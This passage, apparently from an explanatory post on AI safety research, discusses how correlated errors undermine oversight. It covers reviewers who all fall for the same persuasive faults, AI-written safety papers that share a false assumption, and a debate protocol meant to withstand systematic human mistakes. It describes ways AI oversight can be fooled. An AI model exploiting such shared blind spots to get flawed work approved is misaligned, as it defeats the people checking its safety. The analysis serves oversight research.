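### Mistakes that supervisors share

Collecting more judgements doesn't correct mistakes that every reviewer makes. If 11 reviewers each misjudge 30% of changes independently, their majority verdict is wrong only 8% of the time. But 11 copies of the persuadable reviewer would still approve every persuasive fault, and would also leave those faults out of their counts.

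Most groups fall between these extremes. If n judges make errors of the same typical size and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is the variance of one judge's error multiplied by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

With a correlation of 0.2, ten judges are worth about 3.6 independent ones. No number of judges is worth more than five.

Bowkis and colleagues worry about the same problem on a larger scale, when AI agents write the research that people use to decide whether the next AI system is safe. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that the system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all are wrong if it is false, that chance is at least 10%. The papers could easily share such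 an assumption because the agents that wrote them share training data and sometimes weights. Human reviewers may share the assumption too.

Relying on a few key papers would make the shared assumptions easier to trace, but if an agent chooses the papers, people must trust its judgement about which evidence matters. Breaking the question into smaller ones doesn't remove the difficulty either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing oversight methods have no good way to recombine answers whose errors are correlated.

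Pooling judgements and weighting them by confidence, two of the methods UK AISI wants researchers to test, are unlikely to remove an error that everyone makes confidently. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a stricter safeguard for debates, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The system attacking a claim may overrule the human's answers on a small share of possible questions. The defender can then win only with an argument that would hold up even if the human were wrong about that share of questions, whichever ones they are.

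The rule may be too strict. A commenter on the post objects that the attacker could defeat a true claim by using its whole allowance on the few answers that matter to that claim. Someone also has to decide how large the allowance should be. One suggestion in reply is to have larger expert teams spend more time on a sample of the questions, to see how often the original judges were wrong. This would still miss any mistake the experts share.

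A more practical defence for the company is to combine judgements that fail for different reasons. For example, a persuasive explanation can mislead everyone who reads the code change, but it doesn't affect the result of a test that runs the code.
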